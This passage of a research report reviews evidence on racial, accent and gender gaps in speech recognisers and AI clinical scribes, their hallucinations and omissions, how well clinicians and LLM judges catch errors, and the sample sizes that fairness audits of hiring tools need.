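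This comparison also faces a serious objection. The recordings of Black speakers came from the Corpus of Regional African American Language, which, according to Scott and colleagues, varies in audio quality and lacks comparable recordings of other groups. The recordings of White speakers therefore came from another collection, with different interviewers, rooms and microphones. Li, Cohen and Pakhomov (2024), in *Reexamining Racial Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition Performance*, call this "confounding by provenance" and conclude that both dialect and recording quality contribute to the poor results. Comparing identical phrases doesn't answer the objection, because a bad microphone distorts those too. Noise does matter in the clinic. *Impact of acoustic and informational noise on AI-generated clinical summaries* (BMJ Future Health, 2025) reports that background noise notably increased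 one scribe's errors, especially omissions.

Scott and colleagues tested whether the gap remains when everyone is recorded in the same way. They had 16 speakers from Washington State read the same list of words, four each from Black, White, ChicanX (Mexican American) and Yakama (Native American) communities. The study appeared in 2025, but the four commercial systems it tested date from 2022. Average word error rates were 20% for Black speakers, 15% for White, 23% for ChicanX and 21% for Yakama. The gap between Black and White speakers was 10 percentage points for Apple's and Google's recognisers, 2 points for Amazon's and zero for IBM's.

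Scott and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to differences in vowels, such as the merging of "pin" and "pen", but their counts only weakly support this. The merger coincided with four of the 1,854 errors that Apple's recogniser made on Black speakers, and White speakers simplified final consonants about as often as Black speakers did. The gap persisted when recording conditions were equal, but the sounds they examined account for few of the errors.

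Zolnoori and colleagues tested four recognisers on 860 patient utterances from real home-care visits in New York. Nurses recorded the visits with wireless microphones clipped to their own and the patients' clothing, and the researchers chose long recordings with little background noise. Amazon's general recogniser had a median word error rate of 50% for Black patients and 33% for White patients, and its medical version had 54% and 37%. Whisper did badly for both groups, with 75% and 72%, a difference that was not significant. The fourth system, Wav2Vec 2.0, was so inaccurate that the researchers dropped it from the comparison. Amazon's general recogniser also missed negation words, mostly in the speech of Black patients. This would be consistent with dropped consonants, although the study does not establish the cause.

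However, the comparison used reference transcripts from only five Black and five White patients, out of 35 recruited from these two groups. One patient who mumbles could noticeably shift the result for a group of five, and 860 utterances from ten people carry much less information than one utterance each from 860 people.

Recording quality may well have inflated the gap in 2020, but it is unlikely to explain the whole gap, since two small studies that controlled for recording quality also found gaps.

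### Which gaps have narrowed

Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, tested nine openly available recognisers on about 26,000 recordings in which US speakers read from the same set of sentences. Black speakers had the highest word error rate of seven ethnic groups in every system. The table shows six of the nine, from the oldest design to the newest, which connects the audio to a large language model:

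| Recogniser | Black speakers | White speakers | Gap in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wav2Vec2-large | 41.6% | 26.3% | 15.3 | 1.6 |
| Whisper-small | 18.6% | 10.5% | 8.1 | 1.8 |
| Whisper-large-v3 | 10.2% | 9.4% | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Granite-Speech-8B | 12.1% | 7.6% | 4.5 | 1.6 |
| Canary-Qwen-2.5B | 11.7% | 4.9% | 6.8 | 2.4 |
| Qwen3-ASR-1.7B | 8.5% | 2.8% | 5.7 | 3.0 |

The gap in points is much smaller in the later systems than in Wav2Vec2, but the ratio has often grown because errors for White speakers fell faster. Qwen3-ASR-1.7B has the largest ratio in the table, but it also has the lowest error rate for Black speakers, so a Black patient would still be better off with it than with any of the others. Whisper-large-v3 is the only system whose gap was small enough that it could be due to chance.

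Whisper's results look good, but oddly, its error rate for Asian speakers was 3.3%, about a third of its rate for White speakers, who are common in English training data. Everyone read from the same sentences, but the speakers recorded themselves on mobile devices, and different devices or rooms may have affected the results. Comparisons by sex are similarly unstable. Qwen3-ASR-1.7B made more than twice as many errors on men as on women in these recordings, but equally many on both in another collection.

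There is less sign of progress for accents. Metzger and colleagues ran their 16 recognisers, released between 2021 and 2025, on eight sets of recordings. In each set, they compared error rates for a mainstream US or southern British accent and the accent with the highest average error rate. The average gap ranged from 9 to 26 points across the sets, and it narrowed significantly over time in only two of them. In one of those two, the best system for Vietnamese-accented speakers still had a gap of 10 points. In the other, which covers British and Irish accents, the gap widened again with the latest releases, returning to its average for the whole period.

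These gaps are based on the accent with the highest error rate in each set, so most accented speakers would experience smaller ones. Sixteen systems are also rather few for detecting a trend, so some improvement may have gone undetected in the other six sets. There is clearer evidence that a newer system can be much worse. For speakers whose first language is Nkore, from Uganda, the error rate in one set rose by 65 points between a version of Whisper and the next system on the list, MMS, which Meta built to cover more languages. A clinic that changes recognisers could therefore create a gap it didn't have before.

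The gap in error rates between Indian and US accents varies by model. In tests by Ginjala and colleagues, Whisper-large-v3 had an error rate of 19.0% on Indian-accented speech and 7.5% on US speech, while Qwen3-ASR-1.7B had rates of 7.8% and 5.8%. The much smaller Whisper-small did slightly better than Whisper-large-v3 on Indian accents, with an error rate of 17.6%.

Models that respond directly to speech are also less accurate with some accents. *When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity* (2026) reports that OpenAI's gpt-realtime-2 answered 93.8% of spoken questions correctly when the speaker had a General American accent and 88.1% when the speaker had a Mandarin accent. For Google's gemini-3.1-flash-live, the figures were 94.6% and 89.8%. Both models gave wrong answers almost twice as often when the speaker had a Mandarin accent.

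The evidence is mixed on whether correcting the transcript with a language model closes such gaps. Fatapour and colleagues, in *Accents Still Confuse AI*, found that Whisper made significantly more errors on clinical speech by non-native speakers, and that GPT-4o restored the lost accuracy. But Alabbad and Alhoshan (2026), in *Automatic Speech Recognition in Healthcare in the Post-LLM Era*, cite an experiment in which such corrections reduced errors without consistently closing the gap between regional accents. The 19 healthcare studies they reviewed, which combined a recogniser with a language model, rarely tested equity systematically.

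### A scribe tested on accents and speech disorders

All of these studies tested recognisers or general speech models. Draper, Leake and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Clinical Summaries*, tested a complete scribe in a simulated British general practice. They had voices with different accents, most of them synthetic, read the doctor's and patient's parts from five consultation scripts. Across 70 consultations, they counted omissions, inaccuracies and inventions in the scribe's summaries. Neither the patient's accent (p = 0.851) nor the doctor's (p = 0.98) made a significant difference.

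This is partly reassuring. A summary can survive a few misheard words, particularly if the patient mentions a symptom twice, so differences in transcript accuracy may not carry over into the notes. But the synthetic voices were clear, and 70 consultations divided among several accents could easily be too few to detect a modest difference. The transcripts did contain accent-related errors, including some in final sounds that affected negation.

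Draper and colleagues also tested the scribe on public recordings of people with five kinds of speech disorder. It recognised nearly every word from speakers with a cleft palate or a vowel disorder. It was much less accurate (p < 0.001) for speakers with phonological impairment, who replace or drop sounds in a regular pattern, such as saying "tat" for "cat". Because these recordings were not medical conversations, the researchers checked the transcripts instead of summaries. The two parts of the study therefore measure different things, and their results do not show that accents matter less than speech disorders.

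### Text that nobody spoke

Recognisers can also write sentences that nobody said, which researchers call hallucination. Whisper produces a transcript piece by piece, predicting each piece from the audio and the text it has already written. During a long pause, the audio contains almost no information about words, but the model may still add text that plausibly follows what came before.

*Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) examined Whisper's transcriptions of people with and without aphasia, a language impairment that often follows a stroke. According to the summary in *Calm-Whisper* (2025), about 1% of the transcriptions contained invented phrases or sentences, and 38% of those inventions were harmful, for instance because they described violence. In one of Koenecke's examples, a speaker talks hesitantly about a boy taking an umbrella, and Whisper adds that he killed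 a number of people. Inventions were more common when silence made up a larger share of a speaker's recordings, as it often does for people with aphasia.

The word error rate is bad at detecting invented sentences. If a patient speaks 1,200 words and the recogniser adds a twelve-word sentence that nobody said, the rate rises by only one percentage point. If the recording contains no speech, the rate is undefined because its denominator, the number of words spoken, is zero.

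Later tests have therefore used recordings without speech and counted how often Whisper writes anything. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Barański and colleagues in which Whisper-large-v3 wrote text for 40.3% of inputs. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) measured 86.88% for the same model on a different set of sounds, and reduced it to 27.33% by adjusting the model's internal activity. The rate differs so much between test sets that neither figure can be a good estimate of how often this happens in a consulting room.

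Changes to the model can help people with aphasia too. *CrisperWhisper* (2024) describes a modified version of Whisper that produced no harmful made-up text on the problem recordings from *Careless Whisper*, although it got stuck repeating itself on ten of them. *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies* (Mei, Choi and colleagues, 2026) calls for audits that involve people with aphasia.

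Ginjala and colleagues found that how often a recogniser invents words can also depend on the speaker's accent. Whisper-large-v3 added 495 words to its transcripts of 511 short recordings of Indian-accented speech. Nearly half were function words and most of the rest were repetitions, but about 9% changed the meaning, as when "grow sea monkeys" became "go and see what happens". Whisper's rate of added words was 9.62% for Indian accents and 0.96% for US accents. All five recognisers built around a large language model had rates below 3.1% on the Indian-accented recordings.

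They then inserted silence into the recordings. When the added silence was a quarter of a recording's length, Whisper-small's error rate roughly quadrupled for African accents but barely changed for Canadian ones. With more silence, the gap returned close to its original size. With the longest silences, Whisper-large-v3's error rate fell for Indian accents and quadrupled for English ones. A test on continuous speech therefore cannot predict which patients a recogniser will mishear most in a visit with long pauses.

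It is less clear how often commercial scribes invent text, since a vendor can cut out silent stretches before transcription. *Transcription Accuracy of Automatic Speech Recognition for Orthodontic Clinical Records* found that DigitalTCO, a commercial tool, also occasionally invented text, so the problem is not confined to Whisper.

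## How the written note adds or loses information

Once a scribe has a transcript, a language model condenses it into a much shorter note. This step can lose or change what the patient said, even if the transcript is entirely correct. Good evidence suggests that such errors are common, and weaker evidence suggests that they affect some groups of patients more than others. Doctors correct many errors before they sign, but they review notes one at a time and cannot tell from a single note whether one group's notes are worse.

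### One statement on its way to the note

Suppose the man whose chest tightens on the stairs adds, "It's worse in the cold. My wife's scared it's my heart, because that's how her dad went, but I reckon I'm just unfit." The language model has to turn this into a line or two of clinical prose.

The note can keep a detail, such as the tightness on the stairs, or drop it. Dropping the wife's fear matters little, but dropping the cold would lose a clue, because cold weather can bring on angina. The note can also rephrase the problem accurately, as "chest tightness on exertion", or make it sound milder, as "occasional chest discomfort". It also has to attribute each statement to the right person. Listing a "family history of heart disease" would be wrong, because his wife's father is not his blood relative.

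Commercial scribes make mistakes in all of these choices. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, put the same consultations through three products. One clinician told a patient that the symptoms suggested gastroenteritis, but the note included the advice without the diagnosis. Another note replaced ibuprofen, which the patient took for menstrual cramps, with nifedipine, a blood-pressure drug that nobody had mentioned. A third attributed a grandmother's cancer to the patient's mother. Two products recorded physical examinations in notes of telephone calls. Those two worked from audio, so misheard words may have caused some of their errors before the language model was involved.

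A false statement is visible in the note, so a doctor who reads "nifedipine" can ask whether the patient takes it. But to notice that the note leaves out the cold, the doctor has to remember that the man mentioned it, perhaps several patients ago. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, also suggests that omissions are particularly hard to spot because the reader has to notice what is missing.

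### How many notes contain errors

Fox and colleagues used 142 consultations, drawn from recordings of British general practice with actors as patients, US outpatient encounters, and 40 scenarios they wrote themselves. The three scribes produced 565 notes. A language model searched every note for errors in twelve separate passes and proposed 5,898 candidates that it rated as important. Two models from different developers then tried to refute each candidate, and a third settled disagreements. This left 618 verified failures across 177 notes, or 31.3% of all notes. About a third of the failures were wrong statements, 29% were additions and 23% were omissions. The scribes had no patient records to draw on, and excluding invented identities and dates lowers the share of notes with a verified failure to 24.8%.

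These figures depend heavily on how strict the reviewer is. Fox and colleagues took 1,295 of the candidate errors and changed only the instruction to the reviewing model. When told to refute a candidate error if this was at all defensible, the model confirmed 9.3% of them. When told to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected, it confirmed 79.0%. Under the second instruction, 96.5% of the notes in the sample contained an error.

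The strict count is probably too low. A physician on the team upheld 20 of 21 confirmed errors and an independent clinician upheld all 12 that they saw, but between them they also judged 13 out of 13 rejected candidates to be genuine errors. (Clinicians may simply tend to agree when someone shows them a possible error.)

This study measures errors in notes but does not compare them between men and women or between patients of different races. Its result on strictness still matters for such comparisons. The strict reviewers confirmed 32.2% of candidate errors in doses and other measured values but only 6.1% of candidate omissions, since whether a missing detail matters is a judgement call. At that rate, if a search found 100 candidate omissions in one group's notes and 200 in the same number of notes from another group, strict reviewers would confirm about 6 and 12, a difference that could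 easily be due to chance.

### Patients who speak through an interpreter

Interpreters sometimes leave out, change or add something, and an AI scribe can copy the mistake into the note. Rabotin, Aguilar and colleagues (2026), in *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, had medical students act out five visits with an English-speaking clinician, a Spanish-speaking patient and an interpreter who made 20 scripted errors. Two commercial scribes wrote the notes. Of the ten errors in interpreting the patient, the first scribe carried over eight and the second all ten. Of the ten errors in interpreting the clinician, the first carried over three and the second two.

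| Original statement | Interpreter's version | Scribe A's note | Scribe B's note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient does not hear well and has ringing in one ear | Ringing only | Ringing, "no other hearing problems" | Ringing only |
| Child coughs at night and wheezes | Coughs at night | Cough and wheezing | Cough only |
| Symptom began three months ago | More than three months ago | Over three months | More than three months |
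| Clinician advises tablets every 6 hours | Every 4 hours | Every 6 hours | Every 6 hours |

The direction of translation probably explains much of the difference. The notes are in English, and the recording includes the clinician's original English, so a scribe can ignore a faulty Spanish translation. For the patient's statements, the only English on the recording is the interpreter's. Scribe A, which explicitly supports Spanish, recovered the wheezing, so it must have used some of the original Spanish. Rabotin and colleagues saw only the final notes, so they could not tell whether the scribes had failed to recognise other Spanish statements or had discarded them in favour of the English.

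A clinician who speaks no Spanish hears the patient's statements only through the interpreter, and would presumably have written down all ten errors, two more than scribe A did. The scribes did not create this disadvantage for Spanish-speaking patients, but such a clinician can't correct it by reviewing the draft. Clinicians can correct errors in how the draft records their own words, because they know what they said. For example, scribe A left out a warning not to use a steroid cream for more than ten days, which a careful clinician could have restored.

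The exact rates mean little because they come from only 20 scripted errors and from scribes as they were in August 2025. There is little other evidence to compare them with. *Beyond Time Saved* points out that most published evaluations of scribes looked at English-speaking patients in straightforward visits. In *Ambient scribe in general practice*, a Dutch interview study by van Linschoten, van Loon and colleagues (2026), general practitioners said that summaries tended to be worse when patients switched between languages or when more people took part. In the British survey *Ambient AI in primary care*, 38% of scribe users reported more errors when several patients or carers were in the room.

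That could disadvantage children and disabled people, since they often attend with someone else. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* describes a comparison across 710 emergency visits in which AI notes matched those of human scribes for adults but were worse for children. A parent's presence may be part of the reason, though the review does not establish this.

### Summaries that play down women's needs

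*Response to Sun and Colleagues* argues that known biases in medical AI, such as those in diagnosis, do not apply when a model only summarises notes or conversations.

*Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025) tested whether language models summarise care records differently for men and women. Rickman took the records of 617 older people in London, made two versions of each that differed only in the person's gender, and had the models summarise both. Meta's Llama 3 showed no significant differences. Google's Gemma used words about physical health 4.7% more often for men than for women, and words about mental health 8.1% more often. In one pair of summaries, the man's listed delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, while the woman's referred to "subsequent health complications". In another, the man was described as having a "complex medical history"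 and the woman as a lady living alone in a town house.

Gemma was mostly omitting details about women, not inventing them about men. Rickman searched all the models' summaries for 54 medical terms and found only 18 cases in which a summary used a term that was absent from the original record. A reader would therefore find nothing false in the woman's summary.

The differences would also be hard for a care manager to notice after reading a few dozen summaries. Gemma summarised each record at six lengths, producing 3,702 summaries for each gender. "Complex" appeared 167 times for men and 105 times for women, so more than 95% of the men's summaries did not contain the word.

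Contrary to the argument in *Response to Sun and Colleagues*, Rickman's result shows that summarising can introduce a gender gap, though it does not always do so. Both models were small versions from 2024, and they summarised short written records, so commercial scribes working from conversations may behave differently. Rickman did not measure whether anyone received less care, but he argues that they might, because care managers use such records to judge how urgently a person needs help.

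### Patients who use their own words

Education, money and culture affect how people describe an illness, and a language model may understand some descriptions better than others. Singh, Deka and Chennareddy (2026), in *Same Illness, Different Voice*, had a model retell each of 1,000 cases from medical exam questions in three ways. The first version used clinical language. In the second, the patient talked about money and work. In the third, the patient talked about family and tradition and used bodily metaphors for the symptoms. Twelve openly available models then answered the exam questions. They were right 63.5% of the time with the clinical version, 54.6% with the version about money and 53.1% with the one about tradition. On average, they gave 26% more wrong answers with the two patient versions than with the clinical one.

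In the clinical version of one case, a patient with dementia was described as having no hallucinations, and 8 of 11 models gave the correct diagnosis, Pick's disease. In the version about tradition, the patient said, "I do not see phantoms or spirits that are not there." Eight of the 11 models chose Lewy body dementia, which typically causes visual hallucinations. They apparently took the mention of spirits as a symptom, although the patient denied seeing any.

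The patients' versions were more than twice as long as the clinical ones and often contained extra details, so tone may not be the only cause of the errors. The gap persisted when Singh and colleagues looked only at shorter retellings or at those with few additions. But a model wrote all the retellings, and three physicians who checked a sample found the versions about tradition the least realistic. The gap may be smaller or larger with real patients.

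These models were choosing diagnoses, not writing notes as a scribe does, but the best remedy in the study resembles a scribe's work. When a model first rewrote the patient's account as a clinical case and then answered from that version, the gap fell from 9.8 to 4.7 percentage points. Translating a patient's words into clinical language can help patients who don't sound like a textbook, at least if another model reads the note. But the models sometimes invented plausible details when rewriting. If a scribe makes the mistake about the spirits, the next reader will see "visual hallucinations" and not the sentence it came from.

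### What the doctor's signature catches

The usual reassurance is that a clinician reviews and signs every note, and review does help. *For the record* cites evidence that it reduced clinically significant errors in notes made with speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. Clinicians also mostly correct substance. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) examined 713 edits to scribes' drafts and found that 40% concerned tests, procedures and other orders, 30% symptoms and 27% medication, while changes of tone were rare.

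But the amount of editing varies widely. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports that physicians in a pilot at a Californian health system changed a median of 9% of the words in a draft and left 14.9% of drafts untouched. Individual physicians changed an average of 1.9% to 69.3% of the words. *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (Cho, Guo and colleagues, 2026) counted lay and clinical terms in drafts and final notes, and found that 4 of 207 clinicians had changed none of them in any section. In the British survey, 41% of scribe users said they correct nearly all of the generated text, and 16% said they correct a tenth of it or less.

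These figures don't prove that anyone was careless, since an unedited draft may have been a good one. They do mean that the quality of a patient's record depends partly on who signs it. If the clinics that serve one group are busier and their doctors edit less, that group's records will keep more errors, even if the scribe makes errors at the same rate for every group.

Planting errors in drafts tests reviewers more directly. PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises an experiment by Biro and colleagues in which 20 primary care physicians edited AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages. Four of the drafts contained errors. According to Epocrates, a medical reference service, 13 to 15 of the physicians failed to deal adequately with the errors. The messages were short, and the physicians had never met the patients. A doctor checking a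 note about a patient they have just spoken to should do better, but the note is longer.

The Dutch study suggests that some omissions survive review. Van Linschoten and colleagues compared 535 consultations from before and after 12 general practitioners began using a scribe. With the scribe, the final notes contained about 20% fewer symptoms, 12% more signs (what the doctor observed) and 18% more elements of the plan, although the doctors said they had adjusted nearly every draft. Some of the missing symptoms may have been trivial, and the two periods involved different patients. Still, symptoms come mainly from what patients say, and the notes contained fewer of them even though the section for the patient's account became about 15% longer.

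Reviewing notes individually is an especially poor way to find bias. Taylor and colleagues asked physicians whether each draft included or omitted anything that might lead to unfair treatment of vulnerable groups. The physicians answered yes for 4 of 356 notes (1.1%), while they reported accidental omissions in 18%. The low figure does not show that bias is rare, because each physician rated a median of only 11 notes, and if a scribe had omitted more for one group than another, the physicians would have recorded the missing details as ordinary omissions.

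### Automated checkers

A hospital can also use a second language model, known as an LLM judge, to compare each note with its transcript. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, a companion to their study of the three scribes. They built 500 pairs of notes that were identical except for a single error in one note. Eight judge designs gave the flawed note the worse score in 79% to 94% of pairs when the error was an added or altered statement, but in 50% to 63% when it was an omission. Ties counted as half, and guessing would give 50%.

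In practice a judge has only one note, with no clean version for comparison. Of the eight designs, those that kept false alarms below 10% flagged at most 9.6% of the notes with an omission. The design that reached 9.6% also flagged 7.4% of the clean notes, so its warnings barely distinguished the two. A judge built on a Gemini model flagged about a fifth of the omissions with fewer false alarms, though it too was much better at detecting false statements than omissions.

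Fox and colleagues think the judge missed omissions because the question "is anything missing?" gave it no text to check. They therefore had it first list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note. If the man's statement is listed as "tightness on stairs" and "worse in the cold", the judge can search the note for the cold and find it missing. This raised detection to 36.9%, with false alarms on 6.2% of clean notes, but the judge still missed nearly two thirds of the omissions. The method worked poorly when the note repeated the fact under another heading.

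People may not have this weakness. Fox and colleagues report that the physicians in Biro's experiment caught omissions about as often as factual errors, though they caught only between a quarter and a third of each.

A hospital that used an ordinary judge to compare groups could find that one group's notes contain more false statements. It would probably miss a difference in how much the notes omit, the kind of gap Rickman found for women, because the judge would give both groups similar scores. The hospital might then conclude that the scribe was fair.

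### Notes that people write themselves

Notes that clinicians write without a scribe are also imperfect. *Beyond human ears* cites a study of home care in which nurses did not document about half of the problems they had discussed with patients. For their companion paper, Fox and colleagues had models check 98 clinician-written notes against the transcripts and found at least one material discrepancy in every note, with an average of 10.7 per note in the British set and 7.1 in the American set. This audit used a different standard from the one behind the 31.3%, so the figures do not show that scribes are more accurate than clinicians.

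Direct comparisons of AI and human notes have produced different results. In *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, 18 AI notes scored higher than clinicians' notes for the same appointments on thoroughness (4.56 against 3.94 out of 5) but slightly lower on accuracy (4.67 against 4.83). Fox and colleagues cite a larger comparison of 11 AI scribes with 18 human note-takers, in which raters preferred the human notes on every measure.

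AI drafts may contain less stigmatising language than the notes clinicians produce by editing them. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Stigmatizing Language in Clinical Documentation*, searched 66,297 sections of notes for 251 words and phrases that can stigmatise patients. They found at least one in 21.4% of the AI-drafted sections and in 24.0% of the same sections after clinicians edited them. Clinicians added such terms to 5,453 sections and removed them from 3,307.

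Many of these terms are harmless in context. "Control" makes up about a third of the matches in the drafts, and it could easily refer to blood pressure. The words clinicians added are more informative. They inserted "apparently" 853 times, which can cast doubt on what a patient says. In 11 cases they inserted "poor historian", medical jargon for a patient who gives an unclear account. Doctors probably seldom say that to patients, so the phrase rarely appears in a draft made from the conversation.

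AI drafts could therefore reduce bias by recording problems that a clinician would not have bothered to write down for certain patients, and by avoiding some of the judgemental language that clinicians use in private. *Beyond Time Saved* notes that clinicians already describe patients from minority backgrounds in more stigmatising terms, and leaves open whether scribes will amplify or reduce this. Zhou and colleagues did not break down their results by patient group. If clinicians add "apparently" more often to Black patients' notes than to White patients' notes, a scribe's draft may be fairer than the note the clinician signs.

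## How many decisions it takes for a gap to show

A physician who rates eleven notes has almost no chance of noticing that a scribe omits slightly more for one group than for another. An auditor who counts errors or recommendations over many decisions can detect the gap, and a short formula gives the number of decisions needed. Detecting a gap of five percentage points between two selection rates takes about 1,560 people in each group. Real hiring and medical data usually require more.

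### The formula for two selection rates

Suppose a tool recommends 50% of group A and 45% of group B in the long run. Even if the software always gives the same applicant the same score, chance affects who applies, so the rates in any batch of applicants will differ a little from 50% and 45%.

A single decision is either a recommendation or not. If the long-run selection rate is $s$, the variance of one decision is $s(1-s)$, and the variance of the rate among $n$ people is $s(1-s)/n$. The variances of two independent groups add up, so with $n$ people in each group the gap has a standard error (the typical size of its chance variation) of

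$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{s_A(1-s_A) + s_B(1-s_B)}{n}}$$

The z-test calls a gap significant if it exceeds about 1.96 standard errors. If the true gap were exactly that large, luck would push the observed gap below the bar half the time. For the observed gap to clear the bar 80% of the time, the true gap must be another 0.84 standard errors higher, because a quantity that follows a bell curve has an 80% chance of landing above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its average. Setting the true gap equal to 1.96 + 0.84 standard errors and solving for $n$ gives

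$$n = \frac{(z_{1-\alpha/2} + z_{1-\beta})^2 \,\left[s_A(1-s_A) + s_B(1-s_B)\right]}{(s_A - s_B)^2}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the false-alarm rate the auditor accepts when there is no gap, and $1-\beta$ is the statistical power, the probability of detecting the gap if it exists. With $\alpha$ at 5% and power at 80%, the two $z$ values are 1.96 and 0.84, and their sum squared is 7.85. The bracket measures how much individual decisions vary, and it is largest when the rates are near 50%. For rates of 50% and 45%, $n$ is 7.85 × 0.4975 / 0.0025, or about 1,560, and one in five audits of this size would still miss the gap.

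The gap enters the formula squared, so halving it roughly quadruples the number of people:

| Selection rates | Gap in points | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 40% | 10 | 385 |
| 50% and 45% | 5 | 1,560 |
| 50% and 47.5% | 2.5 | 6,270 |
| 50% and 49% | 1 | 39,200 |

This is why the VoxDev experiment, which found effects of less than two percentage points, needed hundreds of thousands of résumés.

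Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, give a more general version in which the auditor can tolerate a small gap. The auditor subtracts the tolerated gap from the true one before squaring. To show that a true gap of 5 points exceeds a tolerance of 2, an auditor would need about 4,340 people per group instead of 1,560. Both versions assume a single test at a sample size chosen in advance, so an auditor who checks after every new applicant needs a different method.

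### A job with 2,404 applicants

This example uses average figures from the pymetrics data to describe a hypothetical job with 2,404 applications, the average per position. Across the whole data set, 3.57% of applicants reported being Black and 14.23% reported being White, which would be 86 and 342 people for this job. Bommasani and colleagues give an overall selection rate of 58.3% for White applicants. Suppose the tool recommends Black applicants at exactly four-fifths of that rate, 46.6%.

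The gap is 11.7 percentage points, more than twice as large as in the first example. But the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.583 \times 0.417}{342} + \frac{0.466 \times 0.534}{86}} \approx 0.060$$

or 6 points, so the gap is only 1.94 standard errors. That is almost exactly at the bar of 1.96, and the test detects the gap only about half the time. For 80% power, the job would need about 5,000 applicants with the same mix of groups.

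Most of the uncertainty comes from the 86 Black applicants. Even with unlimited White applicants, the power would stay just under 60%. Splitting the same 428 people evenly between the groups would give a power of about 68%. Singh and colleagues show that the best split is in proportion to the standard deviations of the two groups' outcomes, which for selection rates near 50% means nearly equal numbers. An auditor who feeds test cases to a tool can choose that split, but an employer has to work with whoever applies.

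The amount of data also varies a lot between positions. Employers decide whether pymetrics may collect demographic data, so some positions have race data for far more than the average of 86 Black applicants, and others have none.

### Small and intersecting groups

A tool could treat Black women over 40 worse than Black applicants or women in general. If half of the 86 Black applicants are women and half of those women are over 40, this group has only about 21 people. With the same selection rates as before, the test would detect a gap between them and the White applicants less than one time in five.

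If a group is small enough, the gap can't be statistically significant even when a tool rejects every member. Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) calculated this limit in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*. If a tool rejects 90% of all applicants, the gap can be significant only if the group has at least 35 members and all of them are rejected. As a rough check, 35 people who each have a 90% chance of rejection will all be rejected about 2.5% of the time (0.9 to the power of 35). If the tool rejects half of all applicants, a group of ten needs nine rejections for the gap to be significant. Tools that select only a few top candidates are therefore especially hard to audit for bias against small groups.

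New York City requires employers to publish bias audits of automated hiring tools, but auditors may omit impact ratios for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) examined 116 of these audits and found that they often gave no ratios for Native Hawaiian, Pacific Islander and Native American applicants.

### Applicants whose race is unknown

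In the pymetrics data, race is missing for 59.83% of applicants. If the missing applicants for the example job had reported their race, and their racial mix matched that of the others, there would be 214 Black and 852 White applicants to compare, and statistical power would rise from about half to 87%.

*What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (Tomar, 2025) lists the usual reasons demographic data are missing: an institution never collected them, people declined to give them, or the records are inconsistent. Sometimes the data are missing more often for one group than another. This is worse than a small sample, because collecting more applications with the same pattern of missing data doesn't correct the error.

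Gerchick and colleagues found that 83% of the New York audits lacked race or sex for some applicants. The NYCLU, a civil liberties group, describes one audit in which part of the analysis covered less than 25% of the applications because race was unknown for the rest. To see how much this could matter, Gerchick and colleagues calculated the highest and lowest selection rates that each group could have. If a group has $a$ known applicants, of whom the tool selected $k$, and $x$ applicants of unknown race might also belong to it, the rate must lie between

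$$\frac{k}{a+x} \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{k+x}{a+x}$$

In the illustrated job, the tool recommended 40 of the 86 known Black applicants. If the missing applicants have the same racial mix as the others, another 128 are Black. The selection rate for all 214 could be from 19%, if the tool rejected all 128, to 79%, if it recommended all of them. The White rate is 58.3%, so the impact ratio could be between 0.32 and 1.35.

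Among the audits that disclosed how many applicants had missing data, 70% of impact ratios could fall below 0.8 if those applicants all belonged to the group in question, and 28% could if they had the same mix of groups as the known applicants. These are extreme cases and don't estimate how many tools actually fall below 0.8, but they show that a ratio of 0.8 or higher can depend heavily on people the audit left out.

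### Guessing race from names and addresses

An auditor can try to fill in missing race data with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines a person's surname with where they live. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, explain how it works. For each racial group $j$, let $q_j$ be the share of people with the surname who belong to the group, and let $h_j$ be the share of the group's whole population that lives in the person's neighbourhood. The probability that the person belongs to group $i$ is then

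$$\frac{q_i h_i}{\sum_j q_j h_j}$$

Suppose 60% of people with a certain surname are White, 35% are Black and 5% belong to other groups. If Black people are four times as likely as people in any other group to live in a certain neighbourhood, the probability that a resident with this surname is Black is (0.35 × 4) / (0.60 + 0.35 × 4 + 0.05), or 68%. If the same person moves to a neighbourhood where White people are four times as likely to live as people in any other group, the probability drops to 12.5%.

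The example also shows who is likely to get the wrong label. *STRATA* (2025) cites a study of Florida voters in which BISG was wrong for 15.1% of people overall and often labelled minority residents of affluent neighbourhoods as White. The formula also assumes that surname and address are unrelated within each racial group. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (2026) calls this a useful simplification that probably fails in practice. Relatives who share a surname and live near each other are an obvious exception.

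Xin and colleagues applied a version that also uses first names to 1.85 million voters in North Carolina who had stated their race. It labelled 140,072 of the 433,825 Black voters (32%) as White, and 82,036 White voters as Black. Errors like these mix the groups and make the gap look smaller. If they occurred at the same rates among the Black and White applicants in the illustrated job, and were unrelated to the tool's decisions, about 71% of the applicants labelled Black would be Black, compared with 8% of those labelled White. The gap of 11.7 points would then appear as a little over 7 points, and the auditor would need more than twice as many applicants to detect it.

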